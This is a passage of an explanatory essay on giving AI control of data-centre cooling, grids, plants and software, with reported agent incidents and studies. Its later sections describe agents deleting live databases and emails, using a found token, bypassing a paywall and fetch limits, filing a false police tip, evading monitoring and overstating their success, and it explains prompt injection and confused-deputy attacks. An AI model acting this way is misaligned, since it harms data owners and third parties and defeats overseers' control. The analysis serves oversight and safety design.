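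The rate of wrongful removals also depends on the denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* states that less than 0.1% of all content was wrongly removed, and that about one in ten removals was a mistake. The second figure is more useful to someone whose post was removed.

### Data that could settle the dispute

Social media users in the EU can take some disputes to an outside body such as Appeals Centre Europe. Suspended accounts were the largest group of cases in its *Transparency Report* (2026), with more than 5,000 eligible for review by March 2026. Because platforms rarely supplied the content it needed, the centre could properly decide fewer than 150 of these cases, and it overturned the suspension in 35% of those. According to MyJoyOnline, Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases.

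The people who appealed were not a random sample, and the cases depended on what the platforms handed over, so the 35% is not an error rate for account bans in general. If a platform sends nothing, the centre can rule in the user's favour by default, but the platform doesn't have to comply. The centre also excludes cases involving hacked accounts or child abuse material, so a European in Rodney's position couldn't have used it.

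The Oversight Board wants platforms to publish how many accounts they disable, under which rules, and in which regions and languages. These figures would show how many accounts are banned, but not how many bans were wrong. To estimate that, Meta could give independent reviewers a random sample of bans made by staff, older tools and new tools, without telling them which had made each ban. The reviewers would need the content, the account's history and the user's explanation.

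If staff were wrong in 10% of bans, 13% fewer mistakes would bring the rate down to 8.7%. Detecting a difference that small would require reviewing about 8,000 bans by staff and 8,000 by the new tools. At ten minutes a case, the review would take about 2,700 hours, or roughly a year and a half of work for one person. Reviewing a similar sample of accounts that Meta left alone would test whether the new tools catch 10% more violations.

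Resolving the dispute over appeals requires different figures: how many appeals Meta receives, what share a person decides, and how often people and software each reverse a ban. Because software may receive easier cases, Meta should also send a random 1% of the appeals that software rejects to staff who haven't seen its answer. Automated appeals would look fairly reliable if those staff restored one account in fifty, but if they restored one in four, many users would be losing accounts that a person would have given back.

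## Infrastructure controls handed from operators to AI

Staff at Google's data centres were carrying out a program's recommendations by hand, and they asked whether the program could implement them itself. Many of Meta's users, by contrast, want people to take appeals back from software.

### From emailed advice to direct control

Chillers, pumps, fans and cooling towers carry heat away from a data centre's servers, and each machine can run at many settings. Ten machines with ten settings each allow ten billion combinations. In 2016 Google and its AI lab, DeepMind, built a system that searched for the combinations that would use the least energy. It sent recommendations to the operators, who vetted them and entered the settings themselves.

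The operators picked up some better habits from the system, such as spreading the load across more machines. But following its advice took too much effort and supervision, according to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018). Jim Gao, who had helped design the cooling plant, says the operators were tired of checking their email about every 15 minutes (interview with Sequoia Capital, *Phaidra’s Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*).

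The experts were also poor judges of which advice was good. Gao recalls reviewing the recommendations with operators at a data centre in Iowa and thinking that the AI had learned the wrong thing. They tried its settings anyway, and energy use fell sharply. They could test advice they doubted, whereas a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

Google reported that the pilot cut cooling energy by 40%. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that Lazic and colleagues criticised that figure in 2018, partly because it was not reproducible. The pilot nevertheless convinced Google's managers. Gao says that Joe Kava, who ran Google's data centres, and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind decided to let the AI control the plant directly.

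### The five-minute cycle

By August 2018 the new system was running in several data centres. Every five minutes, it took readings from thousands of sensors and fed them to neural networks in the cloud, which predicted how different settings would affect energy use and temperature. The software ruled out settings that would break a safety limit and sent the data centre the remaining ones with the lowest predicted energy use. The data centre's local control system checked these against its own limits before applying them.

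A five-minute cycle produces 96 decisions in an eight-hour shift. An operator who needed four minutes to vet and enter each one would spend almost six and a half hours on them.

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, explain the selection rule for a closely related system that DeepMind and Google tested in other buildings. Several neural networks predict what each combination of settings would do to a reading such as water temperature. The software keeps a combination only if

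$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u$$

Here *μ* is the average prediction, *σ* measures how much the networks' predictions differ, *u* is the limit, and *α* sets how cautious the software is. Suppose the water must stay at or below 8°C and *α* is 2. Settings with an average prediction of 7.0°C and a *σ* of 0.3 pass, because 7.0 + 2 × 0.3 = 7.6, but settings with a lower prediction of 6.8°C and a *σ* of 0.8 fail, because 6.8 + 2 × 0.8 = 8.4.

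This protects the plant only if the networks disagree when they are likely to be wrong. Luo and colleagues found that ordinary accuracy tests could miss a serious fault. The old controller had kept many settings almost constant, so a model could predict its results well without using those settings, but would then be useless for choosing new ones. The researchers therefore also tested whether a model's predictions changed as cooling engineers expected when they moved, for example, a chiller's target temperature by half a degree Fahrenheit.

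### Eight safeguards

Google's operators no longer approved each change, so in Baum and Laux's terms they had moved from in the loop to on the loop. Gamble and Gao list eight mechanisms that Google put around the system:

| Safeguard | What it does |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Rules out actions in which the software has low confidence |
| Two-layer verification | Checks actions against limits the operators defined, then against the local system's limits |
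| Constant communication | Keeps the cloud software and the plant in contact |
| Continuous monitoring | Watches for breaches of the safety limits |
| Automatic failover | Switches to a neutral state after a breach |
| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes during a failover |
| Rules and heuristics | Run the plant when the AI does not |
| Human override | Takes priority over any action by the AI |

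Only the last of these needs a person to act at the time. The operators' other contribution was setting the limits beforehand. Because of the second check at the plant, a fault in the cloud software can't by itself push the equipment past the local limits.

The override is easier to use because it returns the plant to the kind of rule-based automation it used before, so the operator doesn't have to run every pump by hand. If manual control were the only alternative, a tired operator with a vague suspicion that something was wrong might well leave the AI running.

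### The price of a narrower range

Google also limited the AI to a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting smaller energy savings. At launch, the plant needed about 12% less energy for each unit of cooling than it had before AI control. Nine months later the improvement was around 30%. Gamble and Gao attribute the gain to more training data, which had grown from roughly 12 million examples to over 80 million. This before-and-after comparison can't fully separate the effect of the software's learning from the effects of changes in weather, workload or equipment.

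They planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Each time, the AI would be operating under new conditions, so a good record in the old range would be only limited evidence that it was safe in the wider one.

The bus company lost its invoice review through a series of small changes that nobody compared with the original process. Google's managers made one identifiable decision, at the operators' request, and the company published what it had changed. Automation was also less risky for others in Google's case, because Google pays for the electricity and any damaged servers and so bears most of the cost of an error. The sensors usually reveal a poor setting, and the operators can reverse it. When an automated system wrongly rejects a job applicant, the applicant bears the harm, and the error is less likely to be noticed and reversed.

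### The method in other buildings

Luo and colleagues worked with Trane, a company that supplies building controls, to test their system on a university campus and in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The AI and Trane's ordinary controller ran each cooling plant on alternate days, and the researchers compared hours with similar weather and demand. The AI used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less in the mixed-use building, and it kept to the comfort limits about as well. These savings are smaller than Google's but come from a better comparison. The team had also tuned the ordinary controller beforehand, which made it harder to beat.

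Writing down the limits took a lot of work because building managers could judge whether a situation was acceptable but had never needed to list every unacceptable one in advance. The AI had to respect 59 constraints on its settings and 24 on the resulting sensor readings. Some of the managers' constraints conflicted and left no permitted setting, and others were so tight that even the ordinary controller broke them. When the AI could find no safe action, it handed control back to that controller, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

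Meta has since adopted a similar method for airflow. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports that a pilot site used 20% less fan energy and 4% less water. Engineers trained the AI in a simulator so that its early mistakes would not affect real servers. Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026) says that by August 2026 the company had extended the approach to its air-cooled data centres and no longer considered it an experiment.

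Gao left to found Phaidra, which sells AI that controls cooling in data centres and factories. Phaidra advertises autonomous control at the drug company Merck's largest manufacturing site. In August 2026, Phaidra announced a partnership with InfraPartners, a builder of prefabricated data centres, and a headline on Phaidra's *News & announcements* page links the deal to a shortage of skilled labour. That motive is different from saving energy, and it could weaken the override, because fewer operators on site means fewer people who might notice a problem and switch the AI off.

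### Power grids

Grid operators have been more cautious. Much of a grid is already automatic. Protective relays, for example, disconnect a damaged line in a fraction of a second, but they follow fixed rules that engineers can test. Control-room staff make the less routine decisions, such as which power stations should run and whether a line can safely be taken out of service for repairs, and AI mostly advises them.

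ERCOT, which manages about 90% of the electricity load in Texas, lists two current uses of AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). The first is forecasting how much charge batteries hold and how much power large, flexible customers will use, and the second is detecting unusual market prices. Neither use gives AI control of a power station. ERCOT sees potential for more automation and better real-time control, but it warns that large language models are not reliable enough to be used alone in critical applications and wants experts to supervise them.

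In Britain, the National Energy System Operator (NESO) is working with Tapestry, a project at Alphabet's innovation lab, to bring AI into its control room. NESO's *The Volta programme* describes the aim as better decision-making and efficiency. The work concerns dispatch, the instructions to generators on how much to produce, so it is closer to action than a price alert is. It is still an innovation programme, and its existence doesn't establish that AI is issuing those instructions.

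California's grid operator, CAISO, uses AI agents daily to help review outage requests. Power companies must ask before they take a generator or line out of service, and CAISO receives more than 700 new requests a day across much of the western United States. Reviewing them takes analysts about 40 hours in total, or roughly three and a half minutes per request. Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that agents now analyse more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night. They flag anomalies, compare requests with past outages and show the evidence to reviewers, who keep final authority. Khuhro works for OATI, which built the system with CAISO.

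What reviewers do with the requests that the agents don't flag matters more for safety than the time saved. Khuhro describes a 2026 panel where someone asked how operators test for critical events that a model misses. Part of the answer was that people in the loop are a second line of defence. But reviewers who read only the flagged requests would miss any dangerous ones the agents passed over, just as the bus company's recruiter never saw the good applicants low in her ranking. Checking a random sample would help here too, provided analysts review it before they see the agents' report.

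Grid operators have good reason to adopt AI control more slowly than data centres do, because a bad decision can spread through connected equipment, and most of the loss falls on households and businesses that had no part in it. Verdantix's *Market Insight* likewise finds that adoption is growing in forecasting and planning but remains limited in real-time autonomous control.

### Industrial plants

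Engineers call the computers that run physical equipment *operational technology*. It includes the controllers that open valves in a water treatment plant or stop an overheating turbine. On 3 December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart ASD's ACSC, and agencies from five other countries issued joint guidance on using AI in these systems. CISA and ASD's ACSC's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* sets out established and potential uses at different levels of a plant:

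| Level | Example of AI use | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and motors | They supply data for training models | None |
| Local controllers | Small, pre-trained models balance loads or keep equipment in a safe state | Can act |
| Supervision of one process | Models spot early signs of a fault and alert operators | Advises |
| Supervision of a whole site | Models predict maintenance needs and recommend measures | Advises |
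| Business networks | Language models and agents improve workflows, often with exported data | Mostly away from the equipment |

The agencies ask owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. If the AI only makes recommendations, staff can put them through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. If the AI itself changes control logic, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds or readings from independent sensors to bring a person in. They warn that a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, partly because the models can invent plausible but false information.

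Every AI-enabled process should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. The agencies tell owners to decide in advance at what level of performance to switch back. They also want staff to learn to check AI outputs against other evidence, including what they can see and hear, and to keep practising the skills they would need to run the plant manually.

Google's cooling system has many of these protections, but its AI runs in the cloud and sends new settings into the plant every five minutes. The agencies also prefer designs in which the plant sends data out and the AI has no permanent connection back in, because an attacker could use that connection. Google's local limits reduce the damage an attacker could do, but they don't remove the connection. A company that wants direct AI control could avoid the problem by running the AI on site.

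The guidance leaves owners considerable discretion. The agencies use the word "limit" rather than "forbid" and don't specify which processes are safe enough for AI to control. The International Society of Automation (2025) has proposed "bright-line criteria" for acceptable uses, which could give regulators a firmer standard to enforce.

### Cloud software that repairs itself

Cloud companies began with monitoring tools that alerted an engineer when a service stopped responding. Engineers then added fixed rules that could, for instance, restart the service without an engineer's involvement. An AI agent can go further by reading the error logs, working out a likely cause and choosing a repair. It may be able to take any action its credentials allow, not just restart the service.

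In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system that customers use to track their cloud spending. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was interrupted for 13 hours, according to four people familiar with the matter cited in the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Employees told the newspaper that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person using them. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which is normally required.

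Amazon disputes the newspaper's explanation. It blames user error, in the form of a misconfigured role (a set of access permissions), and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

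The two accounts are compatible on the main point, since Kiro could have chosen to delete the environment and the misconfigured role could have allowed it. Amazon is right that a person with those permissions could have done the same. But an agent can decide to delete something as a way to solve another problem, whereas an ordinary script deletes something only if its author told it to. Giving excessive permissions to an agent is therefore riskier than giving them to a script, even if a person made the original mistake. Neither account establishes whether Kiro asked the engineer for approval before the deletion and received it.

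Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. One incident isn't enough to test that claim. A fair comparison would need the number of changes and failures, both with and without AI. In response to the incident, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which puts a second person back into the process.

The Financial Times also reported an earlier disruption involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon told the newspaper that the disruption had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. It later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

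Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, including one that kept customers from checking out for six hours. Another Fortune (2026) article summarises press reports that internal documents had named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but that someone removed the reference before a meeting about the outages.

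Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributes the incident to user error and says its systems let the error spread further than it should have. It also denies reports that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI.

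According to Amazon, the tool only gave advice in March and a person carried it out, so withholding credentials from the tool would not have prevented the mistake. A second engineer could have caught it, but only by knowing that the wiki was out of date or by checking the advice against the live system.

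## How tools and credentials let AI agents act

In Amazon's March incident, an engineer acted on bad advice from an AI tool. In December, according to the Financial Times, Kiro deleted a live environment itself. The difference was that in December, the software around the model turned its text into commands and ran them with an engineer's permissions.

### A tool call, step by step

Suppose a buyer tells the marketplace's complaints agent that seller 4471 sent an empty box.

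1. The agent's program sends the model one long text. It contains the marketplace's instructions, the buyer's message and a description of each available tool.
2. The model writes a request in a fixed format, such as `{"tool": "freeze_payouts", "seller": 4471, "reason": "empty box"}`. Nothing has happened to the seller yet.
3. The program reads the request. It may check only the format, or it may also check whether the agent is allowed to freeze this seller. Some programs show the request to a person and wait.
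4. The program attaches a credential and sends the request to the payments API.
5. The API checks the credential and freezes the payouts.
6. The program adds the result to the text, and the model writes another request or a final answer.

The API receives a seller number, a reason and a valid credential. None of these shows whether an analyst spent ten minutes reviewing the sales history or a model wrote one line. A format check at step 3 doesn't help much, since it would also pass a freeze on seller 4417, who has done nothing wrong.

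Step 6 creates another problem because web pages, emails and tool results enter the same text as the owner's instructions, and models can't reliably tell them apart. A dishonest buyer could write in his complaint that marketplace policy requires an immediate freeze, and the model might act on it. Security researchers call such planted instructions *prompt injection*.

Tools also differ in how much they allow. "freeze_payouts" does one thing, but a tool that runs any command on a computer can use any files, programs and stored passwords on it. A short list of tools may therefore give little idea of what an agent can do.

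### The Model Context Protocol

Developers used to write a separate connection for each pair of programs, so linking ten AI applications to twenty services could take 200 connections. With the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, each application and each service has to support the protocol only once, so developers write 30 pieces of software instead.

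A service connects to an AI application through an *MCP server*, a program that offers a list of tools with a name, a description and an input format for each. The application fetches the list and adds the descriptions to the text the model reads. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the application passes it to the server, which carries it out.

Suppose the marketplace's support staff have an assistant that can only look up orders. If someone types "Can you deal with seller 4471?", it recommends freezing the seller's payouts. A team leader then connects the payments server so that the assistant can also look up payout dates. Like the hold rule at the bus company, this change needs no programmer. The server also offers tools for freezing payouts and changing bank details, and the application adds them all. The next time someone asks about seller 4471, the assistant may freeze the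 payouts instead of recommending it, although its model and instructions have not changed.

Two tools that are harmless on their own can also be dangerous together. An assistant that can read a private inbox and send email could follow a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The protocol lets a server label its tools as read-only or destructive, which can help an application decide when to ask for approval. But the label doesn't restrict what a tool does, so a tool wrongly labelled read-only can still delete data. The server's owner can also add tools after the customer has reviewed the connection.

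Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*, reports a survey by Salt Security in which 32.9% of respondents had found unauthorised, unofficial or misconfigured MCP servers in their organisations in the past year. Salt sells security software. Its figure combines servers that staff connected without permission with ones they merely set up badly, so it is weak evidence of how many servers gave an agent dangerous powers.

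### Three places to put a limit

Suppose the marketplace wants a person to approve any freeze on a seller with sales above £10,000 a month. It can put this rule in the prompt (the instructions it gives the model), in the agent's program or in the target system (here, the payments system).

| Where the limit is | What the marketplace does | If the model requests the freeze anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Writes "Ask before freezing a large seller" in the instructions | The freeze goes ahead |
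| Agent's program | Adds code that looks up the seller's sales and waits for a person | The program holds the request, unless the agent can reach the API another way |
| Target system | Gives the agent a credential that can't freeze large sellers | The API refuses, whichever program sent the request |

Only the program and the target system enforce the limit. A model usually follows its prompt, so a limit written there can look enforced for months. Prompts are useful for limits that are hard to put into code, such as "Don't press a customer who seems upset", but they are unreliable for a limit that has to hold every time.

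### OpenClaw: an instruction that dropped out

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to services such as email. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, tested it on a small inbox for weeks without trouble, then connected it to her main inbox in February 2026. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to".

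The agent started deleting emails. Yue told it to stop, but she could not halt it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on. TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only an attempt to delete them.

Yue said the agent had lost her instruction during *context compaction*. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation approaches the limit, the agent's program replaces the earlier part with a summary, which can omit details. Suppose the limit is 150,000 words and an average email has 300. A test inbox of 100 emails comes to 30,000 words and never triggers compaction, but a real inbox of 3,000 emails comes to 900,000 words and triggers it several times. In that case, testing the agent on the smaller inbox could not have revealed the fault.

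When Yue later asked whether it remembered her instruction, the agent replied "Yes, I remember, and I violated it", according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). This reply is weak evidence against her explanation, because her question put the instruction back into the model's input, and a model can write a plausible confession whether or not the instruction was there when it deleted the emails.

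Her orders to stop had the same weakness as the original instruction, because a message typed into the conversation is just more text for the model unless the program treats it as a command to end the loop. Shutting down the program doesn't depend on the model.

Yue had asked only for suggestions, which the agent could have made with read access. With a read-only credential, it couldn't have deleted or archived anything, even after losing the instruction.

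### PocketOS: a token with too much access

PocketOS sells reservation and payment software to car rental companies. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Jer Crane, writes that in April 2026 a coding agent deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it in a single request. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The agent was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. When it found a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a *volume*, a block of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. The volume held the live data. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* (2026) explains that the agent used a token it had found, and PocketOS hadn't realised the token allowed this kind of access.

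The Verge advises some caution about the details, because part of the story comes from the chatbot's own account of what it did. The deletion itself is better established. Railway helped recover the data and then improved its safeguards, according to the AI Incident Database.

The ledger agent's owner had deliberately given it write access, but PocketOS's agent found an access token in files it could read. In practice, an agent can do anything allowed by any credential it can reach. A manager reviewing the PocketOS agent's tools might have seen only that it could edit files and run commands, and nothing about Railway's storage. To learn what the agent could destroy, the manager would have had to search the same files for tokens and check what each one allowed.

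A human programmer with the token could have made the same mistake, but many would hesitate before using an unfamiliar token to delete something, giving a colleague a chance to object. The deletion took nine seconds, so nobody at PocketOS had that chance.

The backups didn't limit the damage because the same request deleted them. A backup protects against this kind of error only if the credential that can delete the original can't also delete the copy.

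### Meta's support assistant: the wrong person's request

Meta deliberately gave its AI support assistant some power over accounts. Locked-out Instagram users could ask it to link a new email address and send a password reset code there. People had complained for years that they couldn't get help from human staff, so there was a real need for this.

At the end of May 2026, instructions for misusing the assistant spread on Telegram. Attackers got it to link their own email addresses to other people's accounts, then reset the passwords. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that they briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member. The attackers also claimed to have taken short usernames with a resale value of more than $500,000.

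The assistant could change an account's recovery details without reliable proof that the person asking owned the account. Security engineers call such a program a *confused deputy*, because it has authority that the requester lacks and can be tricked into using it for them. The assistant's credential was valid and it was doing the kind of task Meta had built it for, so a rule limiting it to account recovery would not have prevented the misuse.

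The attackers said their method failed on accounts with *multi-factor authentication*, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. This is only the attackers' word, but Krebs on Security also thought that even the weakest form of multi-factor authentication would probably have blocked them. If they were right, the same request to the same assistant could succeed or fail depending on a check outside the conversation.

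Ian Goldin, a researcher at the security group Black Lotus Labs, points out that attackers trick human support staff too. But a story that works on one employee may fail with the next, and staff can warn one another. Every Instagram user dealt with the same assistant, so one set of instructions could work for many attackers on the same weekend. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the company had fixed the problem and was securing the affected accounts.

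### How often agents exceed their authority

Three incidents are too few to show how common the problem is. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to measure it in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. The researchers, mostly at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, collected 44 real cases of agents doing more than their users had authorised and built 286 test tasks from those cases.

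Each task has what they call an authorisation contract,

$$\mathcal{A} = (I, \mathcal{C}, \mathcal{O})$$

where *I* is the user's instruction, *C* is the list of criteria for completing the task, and *O* is the list of actions that go beyond the instruction. An agent exceeds its authority if it takes at least one action in *O*, even if it completes the task and does no harm. In one task, the user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. Reading the forum is fine, but posting the user's code there is in *O*.

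Every task also includes some pressure to overstep, such as a vague instruction, an urgent item next to the one the user asked about, or a forged approval planted by a stranger. The agent can always finish the task without overstepping. It can also ask the user, simulated by another model, who refuses any action in *O*.

The researchers deliberately left out access controls, so agents could take the forbidden actions. The study therefore tests how well agents respect limits that are stated but not enforced.

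They ran every task on four models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM 5.3. Each model worked at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent programs, which made 24 combinations and 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, with rates ranging from 10.5% for one GPT-5.6 Sol combination to 26.6% for one with GLM 5.3. The rate also varied by program. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's program and 18.9% in Anthropic's.

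Runs that completed the task were no less likely to go beyond the user's authority. Of 6,327 such runs, 1,209 did so, again about 19%. A manager who checks only whether the task was completed would miss all of them.

| Comparison | Rates of exceeding authority | Statistically clear difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% and 19.1% | No |
| Overstepping causes direct harm, or doesn't | 17.9% and 20.8% | No |
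| Planted malicious instruction, or ordinary pressure | 17.6% and 23.5% | Yes |
| Agent asked the user before finishing, or didn't | 14.0% and 21.6% | Yes |

A gap of this size between harmful and harmless cases could easily be chance, although SmarterArticles treats it as a real finding. The result for ordinary pressure is more reliable, and it matters for choosing defences because a filter that catches planted instructions would do nothing about a vague request from the agent's own user.

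Agents asked the simulated user a question before finishing in about a third of runs, and the odds of overstepping were 40% lower in those runs, even after the researchers allowed for the model, program, reasoning effort and subject area. But asking more often may not help as much as this suggests, because the tasks where agents asked may have been the ones where the boundary was easier to notice. The simulated user also answered every question and never tired of them. Zhang and colleagues accept that it would take studies with real people to establish whether asking causes the improvement.

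The researchers built the tasks around situations that had already led agents to overstep, so the 19.2% rate does not apply to everyday use, although they tell readers to expect one overstep in every five tasks they delegate. Nobody knows what share of everyday tasks contain such situations. If it were one in ten, and agents never overstepped in the other nine, the overall rate would be about 1.9%.

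Other features of the study could make the figure too low. The study counts only the actions listed for each task, so an agent that did something else it shouldn't have would pass. Runs were also limited to five minutes and 35 turns, so conversations had little time to grow long enough for an instruction to drop out, as Yue's apparently did. The scoring looks reliable. A model judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with its verdict on authority in 97.

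There is less evidence from real use. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Selena Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. She found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2% of sessions, and severe cases of agents overstating their success in about 2%. Some of these agents had merged code into a project's main version without authorisation. The Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon team measured different behaviour, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. At the rate Zhang found, a company that runs 500 such sessions a day would have about ten severe cases of each kind daily.

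*Permitted but Unauthorized*, a paper from November 2026, adds the enforcement that the larger study left out. It describes several agents that share systems, each responsible for certain resources but technically able to interfere with the others'. A separate software layer that checked authority blocked the interference. When the agents could succeed at their task, it also prevented most of the harm to other agents. The layer couldn't stop an agent from misreporting the state of its own work to put another at a disadvantage, because misreporting required no forbidden access.

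### Anthropic's October disclosure

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four categories of unauthorised action by the company's own agents during tests and internal work. The agents exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in a tool for fetching web pages.

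In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, reached a web page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia in July and used a form to send the police an invented tip. Anthropic had told the model to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The prompt forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but Anthropic said "the instructions did not rule out form submissions" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic: Claude Sent Philadelphia Police False Murder Tip*, 2026).

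The police said the tip was flagged as spam and never reached an investigator. They also criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Yue's agent seems to have lost a clear instruction, but this one may have followed its instructions exactly. Whoever wrote the list of forbidden actions hadn't thought of a police tip form. Code that blocks a list of actions can have the same gap. A safer design would let the agent read pages but block it from sending anything except to particular sites.

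Cross (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that in May and August, agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website after their practice environments failed to load. Those environments were supposed to keep the agents away from the real site, but did so only when they loaded.

Another agent obtained its own credential. Anthropic was using Claude for an internal statistics project when the model requested an access token from an old version of a Georgia state website. It used the token to retrieve vote totals that the state normally charges for. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall, Anthropic Confirms* (2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed later in October that nobody had asked Claude to do this. The company said that the model had not seen individual voter records or changed any votes. Removing stray tokens from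 an agent's files might have saved PocketOS, but it would not have helped here because the website issued the token.

The link-shortening cases show that an enforced limit can still be bypassed. For example, if a program checks the address in each request against a list of blocked sites, a short link that redirects to one of those sites may pass. The check has to apply to the page the agent finally reaches.

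Anthropic judged that these actions had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the security incidents it had reported earlier. In three of those incidents, models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models could reach the internet because someone had misconfigured an outside company's test environment. Anthropic's comparison is reasonable, but it is assessing its own models, and the Philadelphia police took a harsher view of the delay. The disclosure also describes selected cases without giving the total number of runs, so it can't be used to check the 19.2%.

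Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches behaviour like these form submissions. Adding them to one prompt's list of forbidden actions would have closed only one gap.

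## Why human approval weakens with use

Real people get tired of answering an agent's questions, unlike the simulated user in the Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon tests. They also learn that the agent is usually right, and they often can't tell from a request what they would be agreeing to. Psychologists were studying how people supervise reliable machines long before AI agents existed.

### Complacency and automation bias

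Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) reviews this research and describes two related problems. *Automation complacency* occurs when people monitoring a machine check it less than they should and so miss its failures. *Automation bias* affects people who use a machine's advice to make decisions. They may fail to act because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission) or follow advice that is wrong (an error of commission). The bus company's clerk would make an omission error if she paid a forged invoice because the dashboard showed it in green, and a commission error if she held a genuine one because it was red.

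Complacency appears mainly when people have something else to do. In a typical experiment, a participant steers a simulated aircraft while an automatic system watches the engine gauges. People who only watch the gauges notice most of the system's failures, but people who also steer miss many more, especially if the system has worked steadily until then. Parasuraman and Manzey explain both problems largely through attention. People with several tasks shift their attention away from the one that seems to be going well, which is usually sensible and does harm only on the rare occasion when the machine fails.

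Researchers have found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Practice did not remove complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, so an employer can't expect much from telling reviewers to be careful. However, laboratory participants have little to lose, and people who decide real cases might try harder.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify benefit fraud and set penalties. The system decided some cases by itself and passed others to an investigator. The agency later reviewed 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

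| Who made the original finding | Cases | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

People often quote a higher error rate of 93% for the wholly automatic cases. That figure, which the Associated Press (2017) reported in May, covers only the about 20,000 cases the agency reviewed in 2016.

The two groups of cases may have differed from the start, for instance if the system passed on the ones with more evidence, so the comparison doesn't show that investigators caught about half of the computer's mistakes. The agency was also reviewing its own work. Even without the comparison, the 44% is alarming, because it means that about 9,900 accusations of fraud did not stand up although an investigator had handled them.

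The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons for the first 6,872 of those reversals. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a quarter and inferred that she was working in weeks when she had claimed benefits. Robodebt's software made the same mistake with annual earnings. An investigator who applied the agency's averaging rule would have reached the same wrong answer however carefully she read the file, so automation bias can't be the main explanation.

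In another 15% of the reversals, the agency got new information by contacting the claimant. A more active investigation might have found some of it the first time. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), trained staff have made every fraud finding since August 2015, and they contact the claimant or employer when they need more information.

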